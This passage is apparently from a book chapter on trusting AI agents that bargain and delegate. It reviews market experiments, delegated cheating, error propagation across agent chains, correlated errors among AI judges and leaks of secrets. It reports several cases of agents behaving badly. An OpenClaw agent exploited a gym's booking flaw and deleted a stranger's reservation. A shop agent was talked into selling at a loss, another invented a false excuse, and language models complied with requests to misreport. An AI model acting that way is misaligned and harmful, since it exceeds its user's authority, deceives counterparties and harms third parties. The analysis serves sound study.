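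Chen's game cannot show which kind of failure kept Gemini 2.5 Flash checking. Flash may never have concluded that D was reliable, or it may have concluded this and kept checking anyway. Chen could ask each agent for the probability that D is right before it decides, but again, a model's stated probability may have little to do with its behavior.

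## Trusting an agent to act for you in a market

An agent that judges every trading partner correctly can still fail the person it acts for. Ana's purchasing agent might inspect the right frames, turn down the dishonest sellers and buy her a sound bicycle that is too small. When she trusts it to buy for her, she trusts it in four respects:

1. Does it know what she wants?
2. Can it get what she wants on good terms?
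3. Does it serve her, and not its maker or the other side?
4. Does it stay within what she authorised?

Ana can't infer much about one answer from another, because they depend on different things. What the agent knows depends mostly on what she has told it, while its bargaining depends largely on the model it runs on. Its loyalty depends on the interests of the firm that built it and on how easily a seller can persuade it. Whether it stays within its authority depends on how it interprets her instructions and on what its passwords and payment card let it do. An agent that bargains brilliantly may still get her a low price on the wrong bicycle. Some strengths also make other failures worse, since an agent that is good at getting round obstacles can also get round those meant to stop it.

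### Project Deal

Most recent research on bargaining between AI agents has used imaginary goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment with real goods, in which 69 of the company's employees traded their belongings through AI agents for a week in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's standing instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a workplace chat program without asking the employees for approval. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

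The company ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants exchanged goods according to its deals. They learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after completing a survey.

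In the real market, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The researchers compared the two models using the markets that mixed them. For the price estimates, they also included the all-Opus markets, for a total of 782 deals. The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

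| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average item cost $20.05, so having the stronger model improved the price by about 12% or 13% for a buyer or a seller. If the two effects add up, an item costs $5.13 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. In the most striking cases, the gap was far larger. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let the buyer bargain it down to $35. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

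The researchers assigned models at random but could not randomize which deals the agents made. If Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities, the price estimates may overstate how much better they haggled. This would matter little to the people they represented, who would benefit from either skill.

How participants told their agents to bargain mattered less than which model the agents ran on. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received roughly $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjustment for those higher asking prices, the advantage was about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The agents could follow unusual instructions well. One participant asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it wrote every listing in that voice. An owner who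 feels in control because her agent sounds the way she asked may therefore have changed its style without changing the deals it makes.

### Why satisfied principals are weak evidence

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals averaged 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. Participants also ranked the four markets by what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

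The price data help explain why. The researchers found 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average (*p* = 0.011), which implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. If the differences followed a bell curve, Haiku would get the better price for about one item in three. A seller would have to sell about 25 items twice, once through each model, before an average advantage of this size was twice its standard error. The average participant in the real market made about five deals.

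The survey also made it easier for participants to compare agents than an ordinary market would, because it showed them all four results side by side. Someone who sends one agent to buy one bicycle never sees what another agent would have paid.

The fairness question has another weakness if the ends of its scale stood for the buyer and the seller. A strong agent's sales would then be rated towards one end and its purchases towards the other. These ratings would cancel out, so the average would stay near 4 even if participants had noticed every bad price.

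The 11 people who preferred Haiku's results were not necessarily mistaken. They were ranking what they had bought and sold, and a person might sensibly prefer an overpriced book they wanted to read to a cheap lamp. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 is also compatible with anything from about two-fifths to nearly four-fifths of such participants preferring Opus. The experiment found that the stronger model got better prices and that its principals' opinions did not reliably reflect this, which is not enough to conclude that people cannot tell good agents from bad.

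That is still a problem, because trust is warranted only if it depends on how well an agent works, and in this experiment satisfaction hardly changed with the model. If Ana recommends her purchasing agent to friends because she is happy with her bicycle, they learn only that she didn't notice it doing anything she disliked. She would learn more about how well it bargains by having two agents negotiate for the same bicycle before she committed to either price.

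The participants were also volunteers from the company that makes the models, selling cheap goods to colleagues they would meet in person at the handover. That company's models acted for both sides. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive or adversarial, and nobody had much reason to cheat. These conditions probably made the agents look more reliable than they would in a market of strangers. A strong model's advantage could be larger where the stakes justify more effort, or smaller if most people have equally good agents. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service, which fits the low level of complaint but is no better than the fairness ratings as evidence of the agents' skill.

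### What the agent does not know

When participants in Project Deal exchanged their goods, one received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had judged his taste very well, but it had no information about his possessions, and nobody could correct it during the trading.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's prediction of it. The two rankings agreed on which book was better in 61% of pairs.

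Anthropic calls this 61% accuracy surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right on average. If two such agents agree to swap books because each thinks its own principal will gain, and each has an independent 61% chance of being right, both people gain in about 37% of swaps and both lose in about 15%. A swap can therefore be a mistake even when both agents bargain well, though the losses would often be small, since an agent is probably more likely to confuse two books that its principal likes almost equally.

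The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. The researchers then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier experiment, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A stronger model is better at getting the book it pursues, but it may pursue the wrong one if it knows too little about the person it represents.

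The same trade-off applies to a larger purchase, such as a $400 bicycle. A better bargainer would save Ana $48 if it cut the price by 12%, as the stronger model did on much cheaper goods. But a bicycle in the wrong size might be worth $300 to her instead of $500. An agent that gets the size wrong one time in four would therefore cost her $50 on average, slightly more than the better bargaining saves.

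Ana could reduce this risk by answering more questions, but she delegated the purchase partly to avoid the effort. As with tests of a partner, an answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. The agent has reason to ask her height, but not her favourite colour if only one bicycle in her size is for sale. Some facts the agent needs are also hard to elicit because they seem too obvious to mention. For example, few people would think to tell a buying agent that they already own a snowboard.

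### Early offers and persistent customers

Someone who knows what she wants can still do badly if her agent stops looking too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated market built by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University. Assistant agents acted for fictional customers, and service agents acted for fictional businesses such as Mexican restaurants and contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. At first it had no information about which businesses could meet its customer's request or at what price, and the service agents had no information about the customer's budget. An assistant looking for a restaurant with empanadas and free parking, for example, might have to ask each restaurant about parking.

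The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when search worked ideally. Their results got much worse as the market grew. Every model was strongly biased towards the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this bias made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as a good one.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy a bicycle, and three sellers have equally good ones, each with an asking price drawn at random between $300 and $500. The first offer averages $400, while the cheapest of the three averages $350. An agent that always takes the first offer therefore loses Ana $50 on average, unless avoiding the wait for the other offers is worth that much to her. She is unlikely to notice, because she gets the bicycle she asked for and $400 is a normal price.

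The indirect harm may be larger. Once sellers learn that buying agents favour early offers, they have a reason to compete on speed. An owner who examines the frame before answering loses the sale to one who says at once that it is sound. Anyone who knows about the bias can use it against the agent's principal, even though the agent isn't disloyal to her. Bansal and colleagues also tested how far businesses could manipulate assistants and report vulnerabilities across models.

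These models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score in Chu and Huang's scenarios is encouraging, but an agent in an open market first has to realise that a better offer might arrive if it waits.

Customers can also talk an agent into a bad deal. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude was supposed to run a small shop in the company's office at a profit, but mischievous employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Developers train language models to help whoever is writing to them, which in a shop is usually the customer, and this may be part of the reason the agent gave in. A test of its arithmetic or its knowledge of tungsten prices would not have revealed the weakness.

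In Project Deal, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its principal had allowed it to buy a gift for itself. The seller's agent replied that it was pleased for the balls to go to "a fellow Claude". This exchange does not prove that the seller got a worse price, but if agents on both sides run on the same model, that model's friendliness toward other instances of itself could make either agent less loyal to its principal. A seller's model might also sway a buyer's through the shared preference for AI-written descriptions that Żatuchin found.

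It is harder to learn from these experiments whether an agent favours its maker, as the travel assistant imagined by Manzini and colleagues does, because no outside firm stood to gain from the agents' choices. An investigator could detect such a bias by giving the agent pairs of offers that differ only in whether the seller pays the agent's developer. Ordinary users cannot do this because they rarely see the offers the agent rejects.

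### When the agent goes too far

In August 2026 the press reported that an agent had done more than its user had authorised. An Australian had asked it to book a popular class at his gym. The agent ran on Claude and used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act through a person's accounts and devices. It found a flaw in the gym's booking software and booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The user then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class. According to The Indian Express's *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent removed the person at the top of the list and said it had been testing whether the software checked who was cancelling a reservation. The software did not check this. The user told the agent to undo the change, but it could not put the other person back.

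This agent did well on the first three questions. It knew what its user wanted, it had the skill to get it, and nobody had turned it against him. Its skill also made the failure possible, because a less capable agent would have found the class full and said so.

Part of the trouble was that the user had asked whether something was possible, and the agent found out by doing it. A human assistant who wondered whether a receptionist would cancel a stranger's place would probably not have one cancelled to find out. People rely on this kind of understanding whenever they delegate. Ana can tell her agent to spend no more than $400 on a bicycle, but she cannot list everything else it must not do to get one, and most of it would never occur to her. The Indian Express describes the underlying question as how much of the process a user hands over along with the task.

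The case also qualifies the advice to restrict what an agent can do, because restrictions are firm grounds for trust only if they match the principal's authority. A member's access to the gym's software was supposed to cover only that member's own bookings, but it covered everyone's. An agent that assumed it was allowed to do whatever the software permitted would therefore break the gym's rules without bypassing any restriction. A spending limit would not have helped either, because the harm cost the user nothing.

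An undo function has a similar limit. The Indian Express cites a guide by Stefano Puntoni, a professor of marketing at Wharton, and the AI researcher Thomas McKinlay, which lists editing, pausing, stopping and reversing an agent's actions as ways for users to keep control. Reversal works well for a draft or a shopping cart, but badly once the agent has changed something that belongs to someone else, who may have lost a place in a queue without knowing why. Such actions need approval beforehand. Routine approval requests tire users and make their approvals less reliable, which is a reason to reserve requests for these actions.

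When the agent reported that it had booked classes beyond the gym's limit, its user had a warning about how it treated rules. Principals may be slow to recognise such a warning because the shortcut has just worked in their favour.

These details come from one report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, and later accounts do not fully agree. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the user took first place in the queue, while the Indian Express reports that he moved from fourth to third, which is consistent with removing one person ahead of him. A single case can't show how often agents overreach, but this one shows that it can happen during an ordinary task. A study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025 found that people mostly delegated similarly mundane jobs, such as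 editing documents, looking for products and managing account settings. The Indian Express, which describes the study, notes that these users were early adopters.

The other gym member had not agreed to rely on this agent. According to IBTimes UK, the Australian offences that cover such conduct require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. No charges had followed. If the user did not know what the agent would do, and the agent is not a person, there may be no offender, even though the other member lost a place.

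### Asking an agent to cheat

An agent can also mislead a counterparty without being asked to. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The made-up excuse did no harm to the two colleagues, who were arranging a day with a dog, but a seller's agent that made up a careful previous owner for a bicycle could cost the buyer money.

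Perhaps more often, principals want some dishonesty but would rather not ask for it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool for writing customer reviews that turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims. US regulators sanctioned its maker. Köbis and colleagues hypothesised that people hold back from cheating partly because they do not like to see themselves as cheats. A machine that accepts a vague goal lets them profit from a lie without having to put it into words.

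They tested this with a die-roll task that psychologists often use to measure honesty. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and reported them, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways: writing a rule for what to report for each number on the die, choosing one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from (honest, sometimes inflated or always 6), or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the first study, 597 people used the method they were assigned. In the second, which had 801 participants, those with access to a machine could also choose to report the rolls themselves, and the figures for delegation cover only those who delegated.

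| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest | 95% confidence interval, first study | 95% confidence interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose example reports | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set a dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. It also fell when participants had to write a rule that spelled out the false numbers, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. This may be because someone writing a rule decides to cheat only once, while someone reporting ten rolls has to lie each time.

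Moving a dial towards profit is a less definite act than telling a machine to report 6 whenever it sees a 1. Some participants may have felt that they were stating a preference, not asking for a lie. This weakens the claim that 85% of them meant to cheat, but it also describes the mechanism that the researchers proposed, in which the dial lets people make money while thinking that they asked for nothing wrong. In the second study, the researchers predicted that more people would delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever method was offered. Most therefore seem to have delegated for reasons other than cheating, and cheated once it was easy.

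The third study replaced the rules and dials with written instructions. The same instructions can go to a person or a machine, so the study could compare the two. The researchers recruited 390 people to write instructions for both kinds of agent and 975 others to act as human agents, whom they paid for following the instructions. The writers said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while outside raters put the share at 40%. The writers did not ask machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked people.

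When told to cheat fully, three of the four language models tested complied in 98% of cases and the fourth, Llama 3.3, in 79%. Many human agents reported the rolls honestly instead, although this cost them money. A difference in wording does not explain the gap, because machines still complied when given the instructions meant for people, and many people still refused when given those meant for machines.

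In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross as tax. Participants instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person, a small but statistically significant difference. The language models complied with about 60% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% across the two tasks.

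Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when it came directly after the principal's message. But someone has to write such a ban in advance for each form of cheating, so a marketplace that forbids false descriptions of bicycle frames might have no rule about batteries.

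All four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current agents. Newer models are not necessarily more honest in this respect, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings. The findings about people should hold for longer, though the participants had only a few cents at stake and were not accountable to anyone they knew.

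### Facing someone else's obedient agent

A salesperson who refuses to lie for an employer protects buyers, and the AI agents in these experiments refused less often than the human agents did. Suppose 100 owners each use an agent to sell a bicycle with a cracked frame, and 20 of them tell the agent to hide the crack. If the agents were people who complied as often as those in the experiments, between 5 and 8 buyers would be lied to. If they were AI agents that complied as often as the language models did, between 12 and 19 would be, even though the owners were no less honest.

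More owners may also want a lie if they can give vaguer instructions. An owner who tells a seller agent to "get the best price you can" has not mentioned the frame and can feel innocent whatever the agent says about it. Köbis and colleagues tested vague goals and language models separately, so their rates cannot be combined into an estimate for this case. But a buyer who trusts an owner after dealing with them in person should be careful about extending that trust to the owner's agent. In the study, almost all the participants who reported their own die rolls were honest, but most of those who had a dial to set were not, though they were presumably no worse as people.

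For the same reason, buyers should be wary of trusting a selling agent because it is popular. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. The principals preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest ones more often when the agents were machines. If sellers choose their agents this way, the selling agents with the most users could be the ones buyers have least reason to believe, and good reviews from owners would mislead buyers.

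An owner whose bicycle frame is sound, by contrast, gains from an agent that would refuse to hide a crack, because a shop that trusts the agent's word enough to skip the inspection can pay a little more. This works only if the shop can find out which agent it is dealing with and what instructions the agent has to follow.

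## Trust that passes along chains of agents

Ana's purchasing agent might ask a marketplace's agent to recommend a mechanic, and the mechanic's firm might use a third agent to judge frames from photographs. Ana chose only her own agent, but whether she gets a sound bicycle for her $400 would then depend on all three. She trusts her agent, which trusts the marketplace's agent, which trusts the firm's. Whether this gives her any grounds to trust the firm's agent depends on what each trusts the next to do.

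### When trust carries over

Trust is transitive if A has grounds to trust C whenever A trusts B and B trusts C. *DCI* (2026), a paper on judging open-source software components, notes that researchers commonly assume trust is transitive. It also reports Jøsang and Pope's condition for this assumption, which is that B must trust C to do the task and A must trust B to recommend someone for it. Doing a task and recommending someone for it are different skills. A mechanic who is excellent at finding cracks may be a poor judge of other mechanics, and a marketplace agent that can't recognize a crack may still recommend good mechanics because it has their records.

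The tasks also have to match. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017), which concerns connected devices that provide services to one another, gives a strict rule for tasks with several features. A can trust C with a new task through B only if every feature of that task appears both in the tasks for which A trusts B and in those for which B trusts C. Suppose Ana's agent trusts the marketplace's agent about steel and carbon frames, and the marketplace's agent trusts a mechanic with steel frames and batteries. Ana's agent then has grounds to trust the mechanic only with steel frames. If the bicycle has a carbon frame, the chain doesn't help her, even though both links are sound.

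Even if Ana's bicycle has a steel frame, the mechanic may treat her differently from the marketplace. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) distinguishes C's promises to B from C's promises to A. If A trusts B's reports about C, A learns only that C keeps its promises to B. A mechanic who inspects forty bicycles a month for the marketplace has a good reason to be careful with them, but that reason doesn't extend to Ana's one bicycle unless the mechanic would lose the marketplace's business if she complained.

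B may also have a lower threshold for trust than A. When the bicycle shop cannot inspect frames, it needs only an 80% chance that a seller will perform, and it may mean no more than that when it calls a seller trustworthy. A buyer who needs 95% before skipping an inspection should not skip it on the shop's recommendation. The shop can avoid this problem by passing on its estimate, say 85%, instead of its verdict, so that the buyer can compare it with their own threshold.

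When A relies on B and B relies on C, A may not know that C exists. A cannot then trust C, because trust requires some expectation about C. But A still relies on C if A's plan would fail when C fails, so reliance passes along the chain automatically and trust does not. Pranav V and colleagues describe a developer who approves one agent's software design and never rereads it after another agent has written code to fit it. The developer still depends on the design, through the code. If the design agent had handed part of its job to a helper, the developer would depend on the helper too, perhaps without knowing it existed.

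Agent A can reasonably rely on helpers chosen by agent B, even without knowing who they are. Airline passengers rarely know who serviced the engines, but they may have good reason to trust the airline to choose and supervise those people. A needs similar evidence about how B picks its helpers, which B's own good work does not provide. Signed delegation credentials can identify the helpers but do not show how good they are.

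Where trust does carry over, it usually weakens along the way. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010) and *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network* both multiply the trust values along a path, so 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.18. This is simple, but it treats A's doubts about B as evidence against C. Suppose B's recommendation is sound with probability *r*, in which case C performs with probability *y*. Otherwise the recommendation is worthless, and C performs as often as a mechanic picked at random, with probability *b*. The probability that C performs is then

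*ry* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

If *r* and *y* are both 0.9 and *b* is 0.7, this comes to 0.88. Multiplication gives 0.81, which is correct only if mechanics picked at random always fail. The formula for connected devices sets *b* to 1 − *y* and gives 0.82. The difference grows with the length of the chain. Ten links of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, but a recommendation that has passed through too many agents to carry any information should leave A's estimate at 0.7, the same as without one.

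### How one error travels

Agents in a software project pass on work as well as recommendations. In the workflow that Pranav V and colleagues use as their example, separate agents plan the product, write its requirements, design it, code it, review the code and test it. Suppose the bicycle shop orders a program for its inspection records from such a team:

1. The planning agent assumes that every frame has its own serial number.
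2. The requirements agent writes that the serial number identifies the bicycle.
3. The design agent has the database file each inspection under that number.
4. The coding agent follows the design, so a new inspection overwrites any earlier one with the same number.
5. The reviewing agent finds that the code matches the design.
6. The testing agent invents twenty bicycles with twenty different numbers, and every test passes.

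The shop then buys two old bicycles whose numbers have worn away and enters "none" for both. The second bicycle is sound, and its result replaces that of the first, which is cracked. Anyone who looks up the cracked bicycle now reads that it is sound.

After the planning agent made its assumption, every agent did roughly what its role required and treated the previous agent's output as settled. Pranav V and colleagues point out that an assumption can be harmless while agents are discussing a design, but matters once they have written code that depends on it. They propose attaching a record to each handover that lists what the producing agent checked and what it could not. An entry such as "Unique serial numbers assumed, not checked" would have given the testing agent a specific assumption to test. But the planning agent could have listed the assumption only if it had noticed making it, and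 no experiment has tested the proposal yet.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces planted errors through a chain of four GPT-4o-mini agents. One agent extracted figures from company accounts, another calculated with them, a third wrote a report, and a fourth reviewed the report without seeing the accounts. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures just after the first agent extracted them. In their illustration, Boeing's costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The next agent calculates an 8.3% increase from the false figure, the writer attributes it to supply disruptions, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

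GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the accounts, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. A wrong number is probably easier to spot than a plausible story built on it. Some of the drop may also have occurred because later agents left figures out. In another of Singh and Pawar's experiments, with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 40% of the planted errors disappeared by the end without any checks.

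That experiment also tested when to check for errors. With no check, 60.7% of the errors remained. A program that matched figures against reference data reduced this to 58.4% when it ran only at the end, and to 16.2% when it ran at every handover and passed corrections on. This comparison exaggerates the importance of timing, because the final check had no way to correct what it found. The program's catch rates are better evidence for checking early. It caught 75.4% of errors after the first agent, 51.7% after the second and 10.7% after the third.

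Checking three times was hardly better than checking once. If the misses had been independent, all three checks would have missed about 11% of the errors (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). But they missed 23%, because when the program missed an error once, it usually missed it again. In about a third of the cases that the program caught, the wrong figure disappeared from the report but the next agent did not put in the right one.

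Agents sometimes reject or revise an error instead of adopting it. To predict how far an error will spread, Yu, Lu and colleagues (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026) ran the same questions with and without a planted error. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these responses along the chain. In the simplest case the responses multiply. If each of three agents passes on 80% of the change it receives, about half of the original change reaches the end. A single agent that passes on only 20% greatly reduces the change that reaches every agent after it.

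Yu and colleagues tested this on teams of Qwen models. Their predictions of which set-ups were most susceptible had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a method that did not follow the chain. They also used the approach to choose which agent should receive retrieved evidence, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points while increasing the text processed by 16%. The baseline retrieved no evidence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

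### The arithmetic of chains and checks

Even rare errors add up over a long chain. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A check after each step that catches and repairs four errors in five would raise each step's success rate to 99% and the chain's to about 90%.

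If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because they all depended on whether the agents had understood the request, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. Shared failures help here because every step has to succeed. They do damage when agents check the same work, because a second checker is useful only if it catches what the first one missed. If two checkers each miss a fraction *m* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the fraction that both miss is

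*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, both miss 1% of errors when their misses are independent, 5.5% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 10% when they always miss the same errors. At a correlation of 0.5, each checker catches 90% of all errors but only 45% of the errors the other missed.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger comparison (13% expected by chance) and 60% of the time in the smaller one (33% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

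*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

These agreement rates describe which wrong answer models choose when they both fail. The formula for two checkers needs something else, the correlation between failures. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were related in meaning. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard estimate of how many independent votes *n* correlated judges are worth is

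*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which gives 2.2 for Kohli's nine. With that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together. Kohli's standard of correctness was the majority opinion of 100 people, who disagreed widely about some of the pairs, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

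More capable models also have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the reference answers might explain part of this, because a mistaken reference makes every judge that answers correctly look wrong.

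Smaller models that anyone can download were right only about two-thirds of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. Suppose a strong judge errs on 8% of questions. Using the correlations from the experiment, a second strong judge would make the same error on about 4.8% of all questions, and a weak judge that errs on 34% would do so on about 3.6%. The weak judge would leave slightly fewer wrong answers unopposed. But it would disagree with the strong judge on about 35% of questions, compared with 6% for another strong judge, and somebody would have to settle those disagreements. A simple vote doesn't settle them well: eleven judges of mixed ability reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, while the three leading models reached 93.3%.

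A different kind of system may not give an independent judgment either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with another type of AI judge.

These experiments tested models that answered questions or compared answers. Agents that inspect each other's work during a task may be more or less alike than those models. Agents in a chain can also fail together because they rely on the same earlier work, whatever models they run on. In the bicycle shop's software, the reviewing and testing agents both took the assumption that serial numbers were unique from the planning agent's design. Two completely different models could have made the same mistake. A person who looked at a few old frames might have caught it, because the frames do not depend on what the planning agent wrote.

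### When a prompt tells an agent to trust

Agents in a chain also decide what to tell each other. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether an agent that trusts another tells it too much. They ran 1,488 conversations in 19 invented scenes. In most scenes, one agent kept a secret and another wanted help or information from it. The keeper was supposed to disclose only what the task required. For instance, a project manager preparing a budget needs the team's total pay but not anyone's individual salary.

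Xu and colleagues set trust at three levels, numbered 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In their published instructions, low trust is expressed by a sentence such as "You don't trust Jay at all" and high trust by "You trust Jay very much". They then measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the keeper disclosed more than the minimum. The table gives averages across the scenes for the main software set-up.

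| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |

Over-exposure rose with the trust level for every model, although in some scenes it stayed the same or fell. Xu and colleagues use the term Trust-Vulnerability Paradox for the idea that trust helps agents work together but also makes them leak more. Their evidence supports only the claim about leaks. They write that task success rose with trust, but they do not define a measure of success, and the success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its over-exposure rates. There may well still be a trade-off, since an agent that shares nothing is not much help.

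Some of the disclosures were also reasonable. In one scene, a gold warehouse is on fire and the manager needs an employee's help to carry out the gold. Giving a reliable employee the door code seems sensible, but the strictest version of the measure counts any disclosure of the code as over-exposure.

It is less clear whether the agents trusted Jay, because the working definition of trust requires an expectation that changes with evidence about the trustee. The sentence about Jay made agents more willing to take a risk, but they may have read it as permission to share, or as part of a character they had to play, without forming any view of what Jay would do with the code. The sentence also leaves open what Jay can be trusted with, and a manager might trust an employee to do his job without telling him how to open the warehouse.

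In some scenes the sentence came with a reason, such as many past missions together or earlier misuse of medical supplies. The agents' behaviour in those scenes is closer to trust because they had some evidence. But the reason changed together with the trust level, so we cannot tell which of them affected disclosure. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the sentence the same and changing Jay's record. If an agent told a Jay with three past leaks as much as a Jay with none, it would be following the sentence rather than the record.

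A developer who describes the other agents as trusted colleagues to make teamwork smoother may lead an agent to disclose more without making those colleagues more discreet. The risk of a leak also grows with each agent in the chain. If Ana's $450 limit passes through three agents, and each has an independent 20% chance of revealing it to a seller, the seller learns it about 49% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences on two of the models. Splitting the secret among several agents reduced over-exposure at high trust from 71% to 38% for Llama-3-8B and from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek, but at low trust it raised the rates from 5% to 15% and from 12% to 21%, respectively. A supervising agent that checked messages before they went out did about as well at high trust, with rates of 36% for Llama-3-8B and 40% for DeepSeek.

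### Trust at other people's expense

Trust between agents can also serve their principals well and harm somebody else. Suppose two shops use agents to sell the same bicycle, which costs each shop $300, and ten buyers come every week. If both agents ask $400, each sells five bicycles and makes a profit of $500. If only one lowers its price to $390, it sells all ten and makes $900. If they keep undercutting each other until the price settles at $320, each makes $100 a week.

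This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. If each week has a 90% chance of being followed by another, two agents that cooperate can expect to make $5,000 each, while an agent that undercuts immediately and starts a price war can expect $1,800. Each agent may have very good reason to trust the other, but the $800 a week that the two shops gain comes from the buyers, who pay $80 more per bicycle.

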